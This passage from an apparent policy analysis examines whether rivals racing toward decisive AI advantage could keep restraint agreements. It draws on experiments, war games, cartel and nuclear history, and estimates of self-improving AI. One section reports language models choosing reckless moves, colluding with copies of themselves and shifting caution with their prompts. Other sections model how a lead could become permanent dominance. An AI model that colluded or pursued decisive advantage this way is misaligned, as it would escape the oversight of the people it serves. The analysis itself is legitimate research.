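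This weak response to danger is some evidence against the idea that a greater hazard would make rivals hold back. But in Fudenberg and Koh's model a disaster ruins both firms, and here a reckless player endangered nobody else.

Fernández Domingos and Han then explored what else might explain the choices. The clearest pattern was that people copied their rivals. Participants' odds of playing Unsafe were about 2.3 times as high if the rival had just done so. Even for this pattern, the evidence is weaker (p = 0.057) in an alternative analysis that allows for some pairs being more reckless than others throughout.

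The evidence that falling behind leads to unsafe play is weaker than the paper's title suggests. After rounds in which both had played Safe, participants who were further behind were more likely to switch to Unsafe. This association is statistically significant when the analysis controls for the participant's opening move (p = 0.048) but not otherwise (p = 0.113). After rounds in which only the participant had played Unsafe, the estimate was slightly in the opposite direction. Fernández Domingos and Han caution that these are associations, not proof of cause.

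Players also copy each other in other experiments. Fernández Domingos and Han cite Dal Bó and Fréchette's (2018) survey of repeated prisoner's dilemma experiments as finding that most players seem to use reciprocal strategies such as tit for tat, which repeats the other player's last move. The survey also found that attitudes to risk are usually a poor guide to who cooperates. Reciprocity can keep two rivals restrained, but it can also turn one reckless move into a race.

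Everyone raced for the same 100 units, so we can't tell from the experiment whether a larger prize would have made people more reckless or restraint harder to maintain. Losing was also mild, because the loser kept the earnings from each round and faced no risk of a setback. At 90% maximum risk, a player whose rival always raced would earn more by finishing a close second, with 16.6 units, than by tying, with an expected 6.8. Second place would be much worse for a government facing a rival's permanent dominance.

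Other research suggests that the gap between winning and losing affects how much risk people take. Fernández Domingos and Han cite several tournament experiments in which people often took greater risks when the contest was closer to winner-take-all or when they were unlikely to win. But such experiments rarely involve repeated races, where players could learn to hold back together.

#### Language models in the same race

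In *Humans Are More Diverse* (August 2026), Pham, Dao-Sy and colleagues had seven language models play the race against copies of themselves. Over the first five rounds, OpenAI's GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 17% of the time and Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite 83%, compared with 56% for humans. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 5 were on the cautious side, at 22% and 33%. These results could matter if governments or companies come to rely on such models for strategic advice.

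Claude Opus 5 raced nearly every time when the maximum risk was 10% and hardly ever when it was higher, a pattern hidden by its average. As the payoffs above show, these choices earn the most for two players who act alike. This looks like successful collusion, but the model was playing a copy of itself, which may have made coordination unusually easy. The result is weak evidence of how it would treat a different opponent.

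Among the other models, Gemini 3 Flash played Unsafe in every round at 10% risk and 54% of the time at 90%, and GPT-5-nano's play hardly changed with the risk. People's play varied much more than any single model's. Pham and colleagues sorted the players' moves into eleven common patterns and found all eleven among the human participants, while 95% of GPT-5-nano's games fit three.

The models were also easy to steer. Describing the company's executive as very willing to take risks, rather than very cautious, raised the share of Unsafe choices by between 50 and 98 percentage points in the models Pham and colleagues tested this way. A model's caution in this game may therefore depend more on its instructions than on any stable tendency to avoid racing.

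The models may not have understood the game. Pham and colleagues checked comprehension in a smaller model outside the seven, Qwen2.5-7B, which recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but updated the state of the race correctly only 22% of the time. This doesn't show that the seven made the same mistakes, but correctly formatted answers alone don't rule it out. The prize was again fixed at 100 units, and it is unclear what winning them means to a language model.

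### War games between states and companies

War games can include the prospect of dominance directly. In Intelligence Rising, a role-playing game designed by academics in Britain and the United States, four teams play the American and Chinese governments and two technology companies. Each turn, they choose policies and research projects, openly or in secret, and dice help settle the outcomes. They race towards "radically transformative AI", which would change society as profoundly as farming or the steam engine did. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes recurring patterns in 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024. Most had eight to twelve players. At least 39 included people working in AI development or governance, or training to do so.

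Players in only a few games agreed to slow down or to develop the technology jointly, and defections were common. After an agreement, the facilitator secretly asked each party whether it would comply or try to cheat. Cheating was harder the more effort players had put into verification, but usually at least one team with substantial research capacity still cheated. Players also tended to leave negotiations until the last moment, when they had too little time to find terms that satisfied both governments.

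Companies urged governments to take safety seriously but often neglected it themselves. When a team was about to deploy the most advanced AI, facilitators almost always gave it the option to wait because of safety concerns, and no team ever took it. Some players did agree to pause earlier, and those games often ended better. This fits the earlier argument that an agreement is easier to keep if it stops development well short of the decisive step.

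The games also give some support to the view that followers will catch up. Several teams often reached the most advanced AI on the same final turn. Stealing research secrets or trained models was among the most common moves, and it could wipe out a lead. A team very rarely won a decisive advantage before the final turn through its cyber capabilities.

Even when the race was close, the runner-up in quite a few games used cyberweapons or military force to stop the leader from finishing, rather than accommodate it. A runner-up that was not far behind could still regard its rival's imminent success as a threat to its existence. The belief that the lead would be decisive was enough to cause a conflict, whether or not it was correct.

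Gruetzemacher and colleagues came to think that a good outcome often depends on an earlier agreement to respect each state's autonomy, whoever wins. They found that players representing both governments struggled to accept that an opposing political system might last indefinitely. They admit it is hard to see what would stop the winner from breaking the agreement, which is the commitment problem again.

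These findings are much less exact than those of the experiments. They come from three facilitators who helped design the game, decided the results of many moves, and later reported what they remembered. Only 17 of the 43 games had written records. The facilitators describe most patterns as "common" or "frequent" without counting them. The rules may also have produced some of the results. For example, a breakthrough that one team published could help the others, which makes simultaneous finishes more likely. Players can presumably tell when a session is nearly over, so they have less reason to protect their reputation in the final turns. Game theory predicts defection in a known last round, so defections at that point may be weak evidence about a rivalry with no fixed end.

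### Small stakes and the missing experiment

A £2 prize is far smaller than control of the future. Smyth's students also played for small amounts, earning an average of about $5 to $24 from the market, depending on the treatment, plus a fee for attending. Experiments with such small stakes can still reveal general habits. Presidents and chief executives probably also tend to copy rivals and to collude better with practice.

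It is harder to say how such habits would compare with the pull of a permanent prize. Leaders have advisers and more time to think than students or online volunteers do, and they might fear a disaster that killed them and their families. But people who reach those positions may be unusually ambitious, and may feel obliged to take risks for a country or shareholders. Some of these differences would make unsafe play less likely and others more likely, so the rate among students or volunteers can't be used to estimate the rate among leaders.

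Players in a role-playing game can imagine stakes that no laboratory could pay for, but they suffer nothing if they choose badly. They may find it exciting to launch an attack that would terrify them in reality. They may also do what they think a Chinese leader or a technology executive is supposed to do. The games are therefore more useful for finding moves that planners had overlooked, such as an attack by the runner-up, than for estimating how likely those moves are.

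A more useful experiment would vary the prize and its permanence while holding everything else fixed. It could reuse the earlier worked example, with points for profits and a 90% chance of another round in place of the discount factor. Either participant can try to take over, and a successful attempt brings a further prize from the next round on. A failed attempt, or the end of a temporary prize, leaves both with nothing for the rest of the game. The experimenter would vary only the size of the prize and whether it lasts for one round or until the game ends. A calculating player who expects the other to stay loyal would attempt a takeover only if the chance of success were above these thresholds:

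| Prize per round | Lasts one round | Lasts until the game ends |
|---|---|---|
| 20 points | Never worthwhile | 44% |
| 200 points | 44% | 4.4% |

If every attempt had a 20% chance of success, only the large, lasting prize should break cooperation. If people defected often in the other versions too, agreements would be more fragile than the theory implies. The most interesting comparison would be between the small, lasting prize and the large, temporary one. A successful attempt is worth the same in both, 180 points on average, so any difference in behavior would be due to permanence. People might, for example, be especially afraid of being shut out for good and strike first to prevent it.

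A war-game version would be simple to run. Facilitators could choose half the games at random and tell those players that the first team to reach the most advanced AI would dominate permanently. They would tell the other players that the first team's rivals would catch up within a year, then compare how many agreements survived in each half. If the players were experienced officials, this would test whether the prospect of permanent dominance changes the judgment of people who might one day make such decisions, though their choices in the game would still have no real consequences.

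## The historical record: cartels, new technology and the American nuclear monopoly

Companies that fix prices have real money at stake, and for four years after 1945 only the United States could build nuclear weapons. Both cases provide evidence about agreements and rivalries with higher stakes than any experiment, but neither gave anyone the permanent dominance that some people expect from AI.

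### How long cartels last and why they fail

The economist George Stigler argued in 1964 that members of a cartel would keep giving in to the temptation to cut prices secretly. Levenstein and Suslow (2006), in *What Determines Cartel Success?*, compared this prediction with several decades of research on actual cartels. The average duration ranged from 3.7 to 10 years across the large samples, but many cartels collapsed within a year and some lasted for decades.

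Levenstein and Suslow also looked at detailed histories of 19 industries, which between them had 50 separate cartels. Secret cheating came last among the main causes of collapse:

| Cause | Share of the 50 cartels it ended |
|---|---|
| Entry by outside firms | Just over a third |
| Failure to agree on new terms | About a quarter |
| World wars | 15% |
| Legal action | Just over 10% |
| Secret cheating | Under 10% |

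In other samples, between a quarter and three-fifths of breakdowns are attributed to conflict among members, but that category includes both cheating and open quarrels over market shares. Technological change seldom ended a cartel by itself. In a sample of 54 international cartels, it was decisive in four.

Members cheated often, but successful cartels usually found ways to survive it. In a citric acid cartel of the early 1990s, companies exchanged monthly sales figures, and a company that exceeded its quota had to buy from one that had fallen short the next year. Such arrangements work only while members can still punish each other. Dow Chemical had agreed to leave certain export markets to German producers of bromine. When war stopped the Germans from exporting, Dow realized that they could no longer punish it and began selling in those markets. The bromine case comes closest to defection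 without fear of retaliation, although Dow's opportunity came from the war rather than from any lead of its own.

AI companies would probably have more trouble renegotiating than these cartels did. A quota based on last year's market shares soon looks unfair if the companies keep overtaking one another. Levenstein and Suslow also cite a study of British industry in which collusion was less common where firms had to spend heavily on research and advertising.

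Levenstein and Suslow's *Breaking Up Is Hard to Do* (2010) covers 81 international cartels that American or European authorities had convicted since 1990. They lasted 8.1 years on average, with a median of seven. Almost 80% ended with antitrust intervention, and only six broke up mainly because of cheating. A third had rules for compensating members whose sales fell short, and these cartels were less likely to break up. Cartels that punished members were more likely to collapse, perhaps because only those already in trouble needed to punish anyone. This is consistent with the theory, in which the threat of punishment works best when nobody has to carry it out.

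The count of six understates defection, because a member can also defect by confessing. American and European authorities offer amnesty to the first company that reports a cartel. The chemical company Rhône-Poulenc, already in trouble over a vitamins cartel, reported a second cartel in methionine, an animal feed additive, but did not report a third in methylglucamine. A large outside producer had already made the methionine cartel nearly worthless. The two members of the methylglucamine cartel, however, controlled the entire world market. Rhône-Poulenc gave up the agreement that had little future value, as the incentive constraint predicts.

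The evidence on patience is mixed. Market interest rates had no clear effect on the international cartels, but having a member close to bankruptcy made collapse more likely. Levenstein and Suslow, in *Price-Fixing Hits Home*, studied more than 500 price-fixing cases that the US government brought between 1961 and 2013 and found that cartels were more likely to break up when real interest rates were high.

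### The cartels nobody caught

Most of these figures come from cartels that authorities discovered, which might not be typical. The average lifespan could be too high, because a cartel that fell apart after three months may never have attracted attention. It could also be too low, because authorities cut short the cartels they catch.

Harrington and Wei, in *What Can the Duration of Discovered Cartels Tell Us About the Duration of All Cartels?*, show that neither argument is enough to establish a bias. Let k be the chance that a cartel collapses in a given year and q the chance that authorities catch it if it doesn't. If k and q are the same for every cartel, the average lifetime is

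1/(k + q − kq)

for the discovered cartels and for all cartels alike. With a k of 10% and a q of 8%, for example, both averages are about 5.8 years. Discovery shortens lives, but it picks out the same fraction of cartels at every age, so the sample is representative.

Discovered cartels can give a biased estimate of how long cartels last when some cartels are more fragile than others. Suppose half of them have a 50% chance of collapsing each year and the other half a 5% chance, and authorities catch 10% of the survivors every year. The average cartel then lasts 4.4 years, but the average discovered cartel lasts 6.3, because the fragile ones usually collapse before authorities find them. If cartels differ mainly in how well they hide, discovered cartels are shorter-lived than average. Harrington and Wei estimate that the bias is modest and that a cartel has about a 17% chance each year of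 collapsing or being caught, which implies an average life of around six years.

Their model also shows that cartel lifetimes alone can't separate the chance of collapse from the chance of discovery, so we can't use them to estimate how long cartels would last if no authority were looking for them, as would be the case for two colluding governments. The data also leave out tacit collusion. Levenstein and Suslow note that firms in very concentrated industries may be able to avoid competition without an explicit conspiracy, and frontier AI is very concentrated.

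These studies also do not measure how much a member stood to gain by breaking away. They show that cartels often survive ordinary temptation for years, but not whether they would survive an extraordinary one.

### Carmakers that agreed to hold back technology

Two cases from the car industry involve the pace of technology rather than its price. In July 1955, American carmakers signed an agreement to share patents on pollution-control devices. According to the U.S. District Court for the Central District of California, in *In re Multidistrict Vehicle Air Pollution* (1973), they also agreed not to publish their results or offer a device to the public unless all of them consented. The carmakers presented this as cooperation on a public health problem. The Justice Department sued in January 1969, claiming that they had conspired to delay the devices.

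A carmaker had little to gain by defecting. As TIME reported in *Autos Cooperation or Conspiracy*, the first device, which fed unburned fuel from the crankcase back into the engine, cost buyers $5 to $10. All cars had it from the 1963 models on, and the government claimed that the companies could have fitted it a year earlier. Later exhaust controls cost up to $50. Buyers got very little of the benefit, because most of the cleaner air went to other people. A carmaker that introduced a device early might have won few customers and encouraged regulators to make it compulsory.

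The Pop History Dig, a popular history website, describes two cases in which a member could have gained by acting apart from the group. In 1957 Ford promoted an exhaust device to the press, and the other companies rebuked Ford. Chrysler had known since that year how to reduce emissions by adjusting the engine, but the adjustments didn't become standard until the 1966 models. California law required exhaust controls one year after the state had approved two devices, and in June 1964 it approved four, all from firms outside the car industry. This forced the carmakers to act, and in August they promised to comply. They used versions of Chrysler's method instead of buying the outside firms' devices, and most of those firms gave up.

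The lawsuit ended in a settlement. An 18-month grand jury investigation had produced no indictment, and the carmakers refused to settle if they had to admit liability, as the same court recorded in *United States v. Automobile Manufacturers Ass'n*. The 1969 consent decree barred them from sharing confidential information on emission controls and from conspiring to present a united front to regulators, according to the Environmental Law Reporter's summary of a 1981 ruling, *United States v. Motor Vehicle Mfrs. Ass'n of the United States*.

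The effects of the agreement and of its end are uncertain. States and cities that sued acknowledged that the carmakers were "now competing like crazy", but did not try to prove any specific delay. Congress also passed much stricter emissions rules in 1970, so the companies would have had to compete on pollution controls anyway. The judge in the 1973 case suggested that industry works enthusiastically on such problems only when government adds a profit motive.

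The German case is better established, because the companies admitted it. In July 2021, the European Commission found that Daimler, BMW and the Volkswagen group had colluded for five years over systems that remove nitrogen oxides from diesel exhaust. Autovista24's *Emissions-cartel manufacturers fined by European Commission* (2021) describes regular technical meetings about injecting urea into the exhaust. The competition commissioner, Margrethe Vestager, explained in DW's *EU fines German carmakers over alleged cartel activities* (2021) that the companies could have cleaned the exhaust more thoroughly than the law required but avoided competing to do so.

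Daimler revealed the car emissions cartel and paid no fine, while Volkswagen was fined €502 million and BMW about €373 million, according to La Prensa Latina's *EU fines BMW and Volkswagen 875 million euros for breaching antitrust rules*. Confessing offered a more certain reward than developing a cleaner diesel, which might have won a company some customers. The law firm Ashurst notes in *The car emission cleaning cartel* that the Commission had never before treated an agreement to limit technical development as a cartel, so agreements on the pace of technology may have been more common than the list of prosecutions suggests.

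Ivaldi and colleagues thought collusion on research very unlikely because rivals can't easily observe each other's work. Both groups of carmakers overcame this problem by meeting regularly and restricting what they put on sale, which anyone could check. AI companies could do the same with product releases. Restricting what they train and use internally would be much harder, and a bid for dominance would probably begin there.

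### The American nuclear monopoly

The United States tested the first atomic bomb in July 1945 and destroyed Hiroshima and Nagasaki with two more in August. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb on August 29, 1949. In the four years between those tests, the United States had the best chance any modern state has had to turn a technological lead into lasting dominance.

#### The Baruch Plan

The United States first offered to give up its monopoly. A government report of March 1946, written under Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal, proposed an international authority that would own uranium mines and run every plant capable of making material for bombs. These plants would be spread among several countries. The plan was designed so that if a government seized the plants on its territory, everyone would know at once and the others could respond with plants of their own.

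Bernard Baruch, a financier whom President Truman had appointed to present the plan to the United Nations, made it tougher in June 1946. He insisted on guaranteed punishment for violators, which no country could veto in the Security Council. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its existing ones only once the control system was working. Five days later, the Soviet delegate Andrei Gromyko proposed instead that countries first ban the bomb and destroy all stocks, then discuss controls.

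Each side was asking the other to take the greater risk. Under Baruch's terms, the Soviet Union would have opened its territory to inspection and given up its own project while the Americans still had bombs. Even after destroying them, the Americans would have known how to make more. Under Gromyko's terms, the United States would have disarmed with no way to check whether the Soviet Union was building a bomb in secret. This was a commitment problem, and distrust made it worse. Two weeks after Baruch's speech, the United States tested another atomic bomb, at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. In December, the UN's atomic energy commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, and the plan could not work without Soviet consent.

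Stalin might have rejected better terms too. He had ordered a crash program in August 1945 and had little reason to stop it in exchange for promises from a country he expected to be hostile. The plan's failure is therefore good evidence that a laggard who expects to catch up soon will resist a freeze, but weaker evidence that no agreement was possible.

#### Why the lead did not become dominance

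The American nuclear monopoly was much less powerful than it sounds. The United States had about nine bombs in mid-1946 and 13 a year later. By 1948 it had around 50, but its bombers needed overseas bases to reach most Soviet targets. The Harmon report, a secret military review from May 1949, concluded that a planned atomic attack on 70 Soviet cities would kill millions of people and do great damage to industry, but would not by itself make the Soviet Union surrender. The Soviet army could probably have overrun much of Western Europe.

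Soviet leaders behaved as though they understood these limits. In June 1948, while the United States still had a nuclear monopoly, they blocked the roads and railways into West Berlin. The United States sent bombers to Britain as a warning, but it saved the city by flying in food and coal.

Some Americans argued for a preventive war, a few of them publicly. The United States was in the position of Powell's declining state, since it expected its rival to become stronger. But by Powell's condition, very patient states won't fight over even the largest shift in power if war would destroy at least half of the benefits they share. Another world war could easily have been that destructive, even for the winner.

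American leaders also thought they had more time. In July 1949, an official intelligence estimate gave mid-1953 as the most likely date for a Soviet bomb, and the Soviets tested one the next month. Moral revulsion and a public tired of war would have made an attack difficult in any case. We can't tell which of these reasons would have been enough on its own. But the United States did lack a decisive strategic advantage, because it had no reliable way to counter the Soviet army in Europe, so we can't learn from this case whether a government would decline real dominance.

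The American arsenal grew large only after the monopoly ended in 1949. By 1953 the United States had over a thousand bombs, but the Soviet Union had roughly a hundred, and attacking it had become far more dangerous. American power probably peaked relative to Soviet power some years after 1949, so the monopoly is a poor measure of the American lead.

#### How the Soviet Union caught up

Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who worked on the plutonium bomb at Los Alamos and spied for the Soviet Union, passed on a detailed description of the design in 1945. The first Soviet bomb was nearly a copy of the one dropped on Nagasaki. The US government had also published a general account of its project in August 1945, and the bombing of Hiroshima had already shown that an atomic bomb would work.

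Copying the design still required years of work. Soviet scientists had to check the stolen information, find uranium, build a reactor and extract plutonium from its fuel. Uranium was so scarce at first that supplies captured in Germany made an important difference. The historian David Holloway concluded in *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994) that the Soviet Union could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without the stolen information. By that estimate, espionage saved two or three years of a catch-up that would otherwise have taken six or seven. In 1951 Soviet scientists also tested a design of their own that was lighter than the copied one and almost twice as powerful. They tested a full two-stage hydrogen bomb in 1955, three years after the Americans.

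#### The accommodation that followed

The United States and the Soviet Union did not reach an accommodation as soon as the Soviets caught up. The Korean War began in 1950, and the two powers came close to nuclear war over Cuba in 1962. But neither tried to push the other out of its half of Europe. When Soviet troops crushed the Hungarian uprising in 1956, the United States did not intervene. After the Cuban crisis, the rivals set up a direct line between their capitals, agreed in 1963 to stop testing nuclear weapons above ground, and limited some of their long-range missiles in 1972.

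The Soviet Union didn't have to match the American nuclear arsenal to stabilize the rivalry. In 1962 the United States still had several times as many nuclear weapons, but its leaders couldn't count on destroying all the Soviet ones before some reached American cities. An AI power that is well behind may similarly be able to stabilize its rivalry with the leader, as long as it can still do the leader unacceptable harm.

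Accommodation was much better than nuclear war, but people in other countries bore some of the harm. Hungarians lost their chance of independence, and wars between the two powers' allies killed millions in Korea and Vietnam. The two governments also worked together on the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, which helped keep most other countries from getting the bomb. It probably made the world safer, and it also protected the two governments' own position.

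### How closely these cases resemble AI

The carmakers and the nuclear powers differed in the features that matter most for whether a defection succeeds:

| | American carmakers | German carmakers | Nuclear monopoly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prize for moving ahead | A few sales | A few sales, or immunity for confessing | Large, but short of dominance |
| Visibility | High once a device was on sale | High once a car was on sale | Program secret, first test detected within a week |
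| Speed of copying | About one model year | Immediate, since all had the technology | Four years |
| Rivals' ability to punish | Disapproval, or matching the device | Matching the device | Soviet army in Europe |

An AI company that secretly broke an agreement on the pace of development could gain far more than any carmaker could, and it could use a new system without selling it. The car cases are good evidence that companies can restrain technology for years when they would gain little by breaking the agreement, but they provide almost no evidence about restraint when one company might gain a decisive advantage.

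The nuclear case is closer to AI in its stakes, but an atomic bomb doesn't help anyone design the next one. The American lead could grow only as fast as people could build reactors and plants, and the problems Soviet scientists had to solve stayed the same while they worked. A leader in AI might use its systems to develop better ones, so a follower making steady progress could still fall further behind.

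AI would probably be easier to steal than the bomb was. Fuchs supplied a description of a bomb, and the Soviet Union then spent four years turning it into one. Someone who stole a trained model would have a working copy and would need only enough computing power to run it. But a leader could put a new model to work across its data centers just as quickly, whereas the United States needed years to build a large arsenal. Catching up faster might not protect the follower if the leader needed even less time to exploit its advantage.

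Preventive war in the 1940s would also have caused enormous destruction, which was one of the main reasons for American restraint. That reason would not apply if AI let the leading power disable its rival's weapons with little destruction.

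## Estimates of how far self-improving AI would widen a lead

Unlike atomic bombs, AI systems already do much of the research that produces their successors. If this turns a small lead into a large one, and a large lead gives its holder power that rivals can't resist, a member of a collusive agreement could gain enormously by breaking it. The evidence for the first step is much better than for the second.

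### The feedback loop

Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, describe a loop in which AI systems that can do research add to a developer's workforce, and the larger workforce produces better systems, which enlarge it again. If the loop is strong enough, it could squeeze years of progress into months, which they call an intelligence explosion. They concentrate on software because a company can use an improved system almost immediately, whereas better chips take years to design and manufacture. They estimate that if AI matched expert researchers at roughly today's running costs, one leading developer could run the equivalent of millions of them, compared with the thousands such companies now employ.

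A growing workforce doesn't guarantee accelerating progress, because researchers tend to make the easier discoveries first. Tom Davidson, now at the research organization Forethought, gave an example in a 2023 talk at Anthropic. One AI researcher takes three months to write three papers. These double the efficiency of its software, so the same chips can run two researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers, the two researchers also need three months, and the pace stays constant. If it takes four papers, they finish in two months and progress speeds up, while eight papers would take them four months and progress would slow down.

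The returns parameter, r, expresses this as a single number. It is the number of times software efficiency doubles when the total research effort put into it doubles. Each new doubling of efficiency then requires 2^(1/r) times as much effort as the one before. Since the AI workforce has also doubled in the meantime, the time needed changes by a factor of

2^(1/r) / 2.

This factor is less than one when r is above 1, so each doubling takes less time than the last. Doublings take progressively longer when r is below 1.

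Suppose two developers have fully automated their research and have equal computing power, but one is three months behind. The first doubling of software efficiency takes six months. At r = 1.5, the next three doublings take 4.8, 3.8 and 3 months. At r = 0.75, they take 7.6, 9.5 and 12 months. The table shows when the leader reaches each level of efficiency and the ratio of its efficiency to the follower's at that point.

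| Leader's gain in efficiency | r = 1.5 | r = 1 | r = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8-fold | Month 15, 1.7 times | Month 18, 1.4 times | Month 23, 1.2 times |
| 64-fold | Month 22, 2.8 times | Month 36, 1.4 times | Month 69, 1.1 times |
| 512-fold | Month 25, 6.0 times | Month 54, 1.4 times | Month 162, 1.1 times |

The follower is always exactly three months behind, but its position gets worse at r = 1.5 and better at r = 0.75. At r = 1.5, the calculation implies infinite efficiency by about month 29, so something would have to limit progress before then.

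Chan and colleagues cite work by Ho and Whitfill that puts r between 1.2 and 1.9 in three areas of AI research. If r stayed in that range after full automation and nothing else slowed research, progress would become ten times as fast within about a year and a half. But the estimates rest on limited historical data from a period when researchers also had a growing supply of chips for experiments, so they are weak evidence of what extra researchers alone would have achieved.

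In a 2025 forecast for Forethought, Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden estimated about a 60% chance that a software intelligence explosion would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one, and about a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten.

### Is AI already speeding up AI research?

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, which Fortune (2026) credits to Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, reports that a typical engineer at the company merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures quantity rather than quality. In a March survey of 130 research staff, the median respondent said they produced about four times as much as they would without AI, and Anthropic suspects that this is also too high.

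Anthropic's tests of narrower skills are harder to dismiss. The company regularly asks its models to speed up the code that trains a small AI model. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times as fast. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it 52 times as fast. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. In another test, AI agents worked on whether a weak model can supervise a stronger one. They closed 97% of the performance gap, while two human researchers closed 23% in about a week. But people had chosen the problem and the scoring method, and the result didn't transfer cleanly to full-scale models.

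Anthropic's models are much weaker at deciding what to work on. The company picked 129 moments when a researcher had gone off course and asked models what they would have done next. Mythos Preview's suggestion beat the researcher's choice 64% of the time, up from 51% for the best model five months earlier. Because Anthropic picked only moments when the researcher had chosen badly, this shows that the models are improving but not that Mythos Preview has better judgment than the company's researchers.

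Some outsiders distrust these estimates altogether. Scientific American quotes the computer scientist Mark Riedl as saying that the big companies are jumping on a "hype train". Anthropic was preparing to go public when it published the report, so it had a reason to impress investors.

The best outside check is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing about fifteen employees. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts the measured speed-up at 1.9-fold (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). When METR included models from every developer, the figure fell to 1.4. One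 possible reason is that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate its recent acceleration.

METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the speed-up. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in computing power was not the explanation, and that it found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. However, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The company said it wanted to remove information that could speed up other developers, so it evidently believes part of its lead depends on secrets.

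This is good evidence that AI is speeding up research at one company, but it doesn't show that r is above 1. A company that hands a growing share of its research to AI will speed up for a while whatever the value of r. Davidson (2026) makes a similar distinction in *Updates from METR report*. He now expects full automation much sooner, but has become only moderately more confident that progress would keep accelerating afterwards, and writes that it "could go either way".

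Rivals would find it hard to judge how far a competitor had progressed. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's July models carried a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research. If inspectors with weeks of access can't settle such a question, a rival that sees only released products is unlikely to.

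### Time horizons and forecasts

METR also tracks AI models' time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) find in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that horizons on METR's largely software tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months. The best public models reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. If horizons keep doubling at that rate, these models would reach 160 hours, a working month, in about nine months.

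AI is weaker at tasks where success is hard to check. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of them useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, found acceleration mainly in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers and developers can easily train models by trial and error.

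The growth rate of METR's time horizons looks more reliable than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyzed the data to allow for uncertainty about how long people need for each task. The doubling time never changed by more than 10%, but a systematic error in the estimates of those times could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short. At the current growth rate, an error of that size would shift the date of any milestone by just over four months.

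Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, finds a much larger discrepancy in data on how AI companies use their own models. At an 80% success rate, time horizons extrapolated from METR's chart were 33 times as long as those on real work at OpenAI, and 41 times as long as those at Google. If the gap were constant, a factor of 33 would mean a delay of about a year and a half. Naam argues that the gap is growing, which would mean that real research is being automated more slowly than the benchmarks suggest.

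The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group best known for its scenario *AI 2027*, reacted strongly to METR's report on Anthropic. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) attribute 80% of the extra 0.9 to AI, which gives an AI-driven speed-up of about 1.7 times. They now think a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows down, by which they mean the point at which a company would rather lose all its human researchers than its AI ones, even if the humans were the best in the world. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually everything before 2028.

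The group's separate methods give mostly similar dates. Simple extrapolations of recent trends give dates between July 2027 and the middle of 2028, and one version of the full model gives February 2027. But several of these methods rely on METR's estimate for a single company, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026), published in August, had barely changed the group's forecasts. Even the group's most aggressive model at that time gave less than a 4% chance of a 1.7-fold speed-up by November.

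The group's record suggests that it has somewhat overestimated how fast AI would progress. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the pace in their scenario, a figure they later raised to about 75%. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 not far below 50% and worries that some people are overreacting.

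These forecasts could weaken an agreement even if they turn out to be wrong. Disagreement about timelines helps protect collusion from unraveling. If the leaders of AI companies and governments all came to expect a breakthrough in 2027, much of that protection would disappear.

### Computing power, experiments and human work

Researchers need computing power to test their ideas. If a developer suddenly had a million AI researchers but no additional chips for experiments, most of them might have little to do.

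How much this matters depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily extra research labor can replace computing power. If σ is above 1, the two are substitutes, and clever researchers can get by with fewer or smaller experiments. If it is below 1, they are complements, and a shortage of one limits the value of the other. If labor and computing power start out equally important and computing power stays fixed, then at σ = 2, ten times as much labor raises effective research effort 4.3 times, and a thousand times as much raises it 266 times. At σ = 0.5, ten times as much labor raises it only 1.8 times, and no amount can more than double it.

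Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated σ using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. They looked at how each company's mix of computing power and staff changed as computing became cheaper relative to wages. In their basic model, σ is 2.58, so an intelligence explosion is possible. When they accounted for the possibility that experiments may have to grow along with the largest models, the estimate fell to −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero and implies that extra researchers are nearly useless without extra experiments. In that case, AI-driven research would take off only if good ideas became easier to find as software improved, which they consider fairly implausible.

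We can't tell from the data which model is right. There are 27 observations, one per company per year, and Whitfill and Wu had to assume that research always used a third as much computing power as training. That ratio came from a report about one company in one year.

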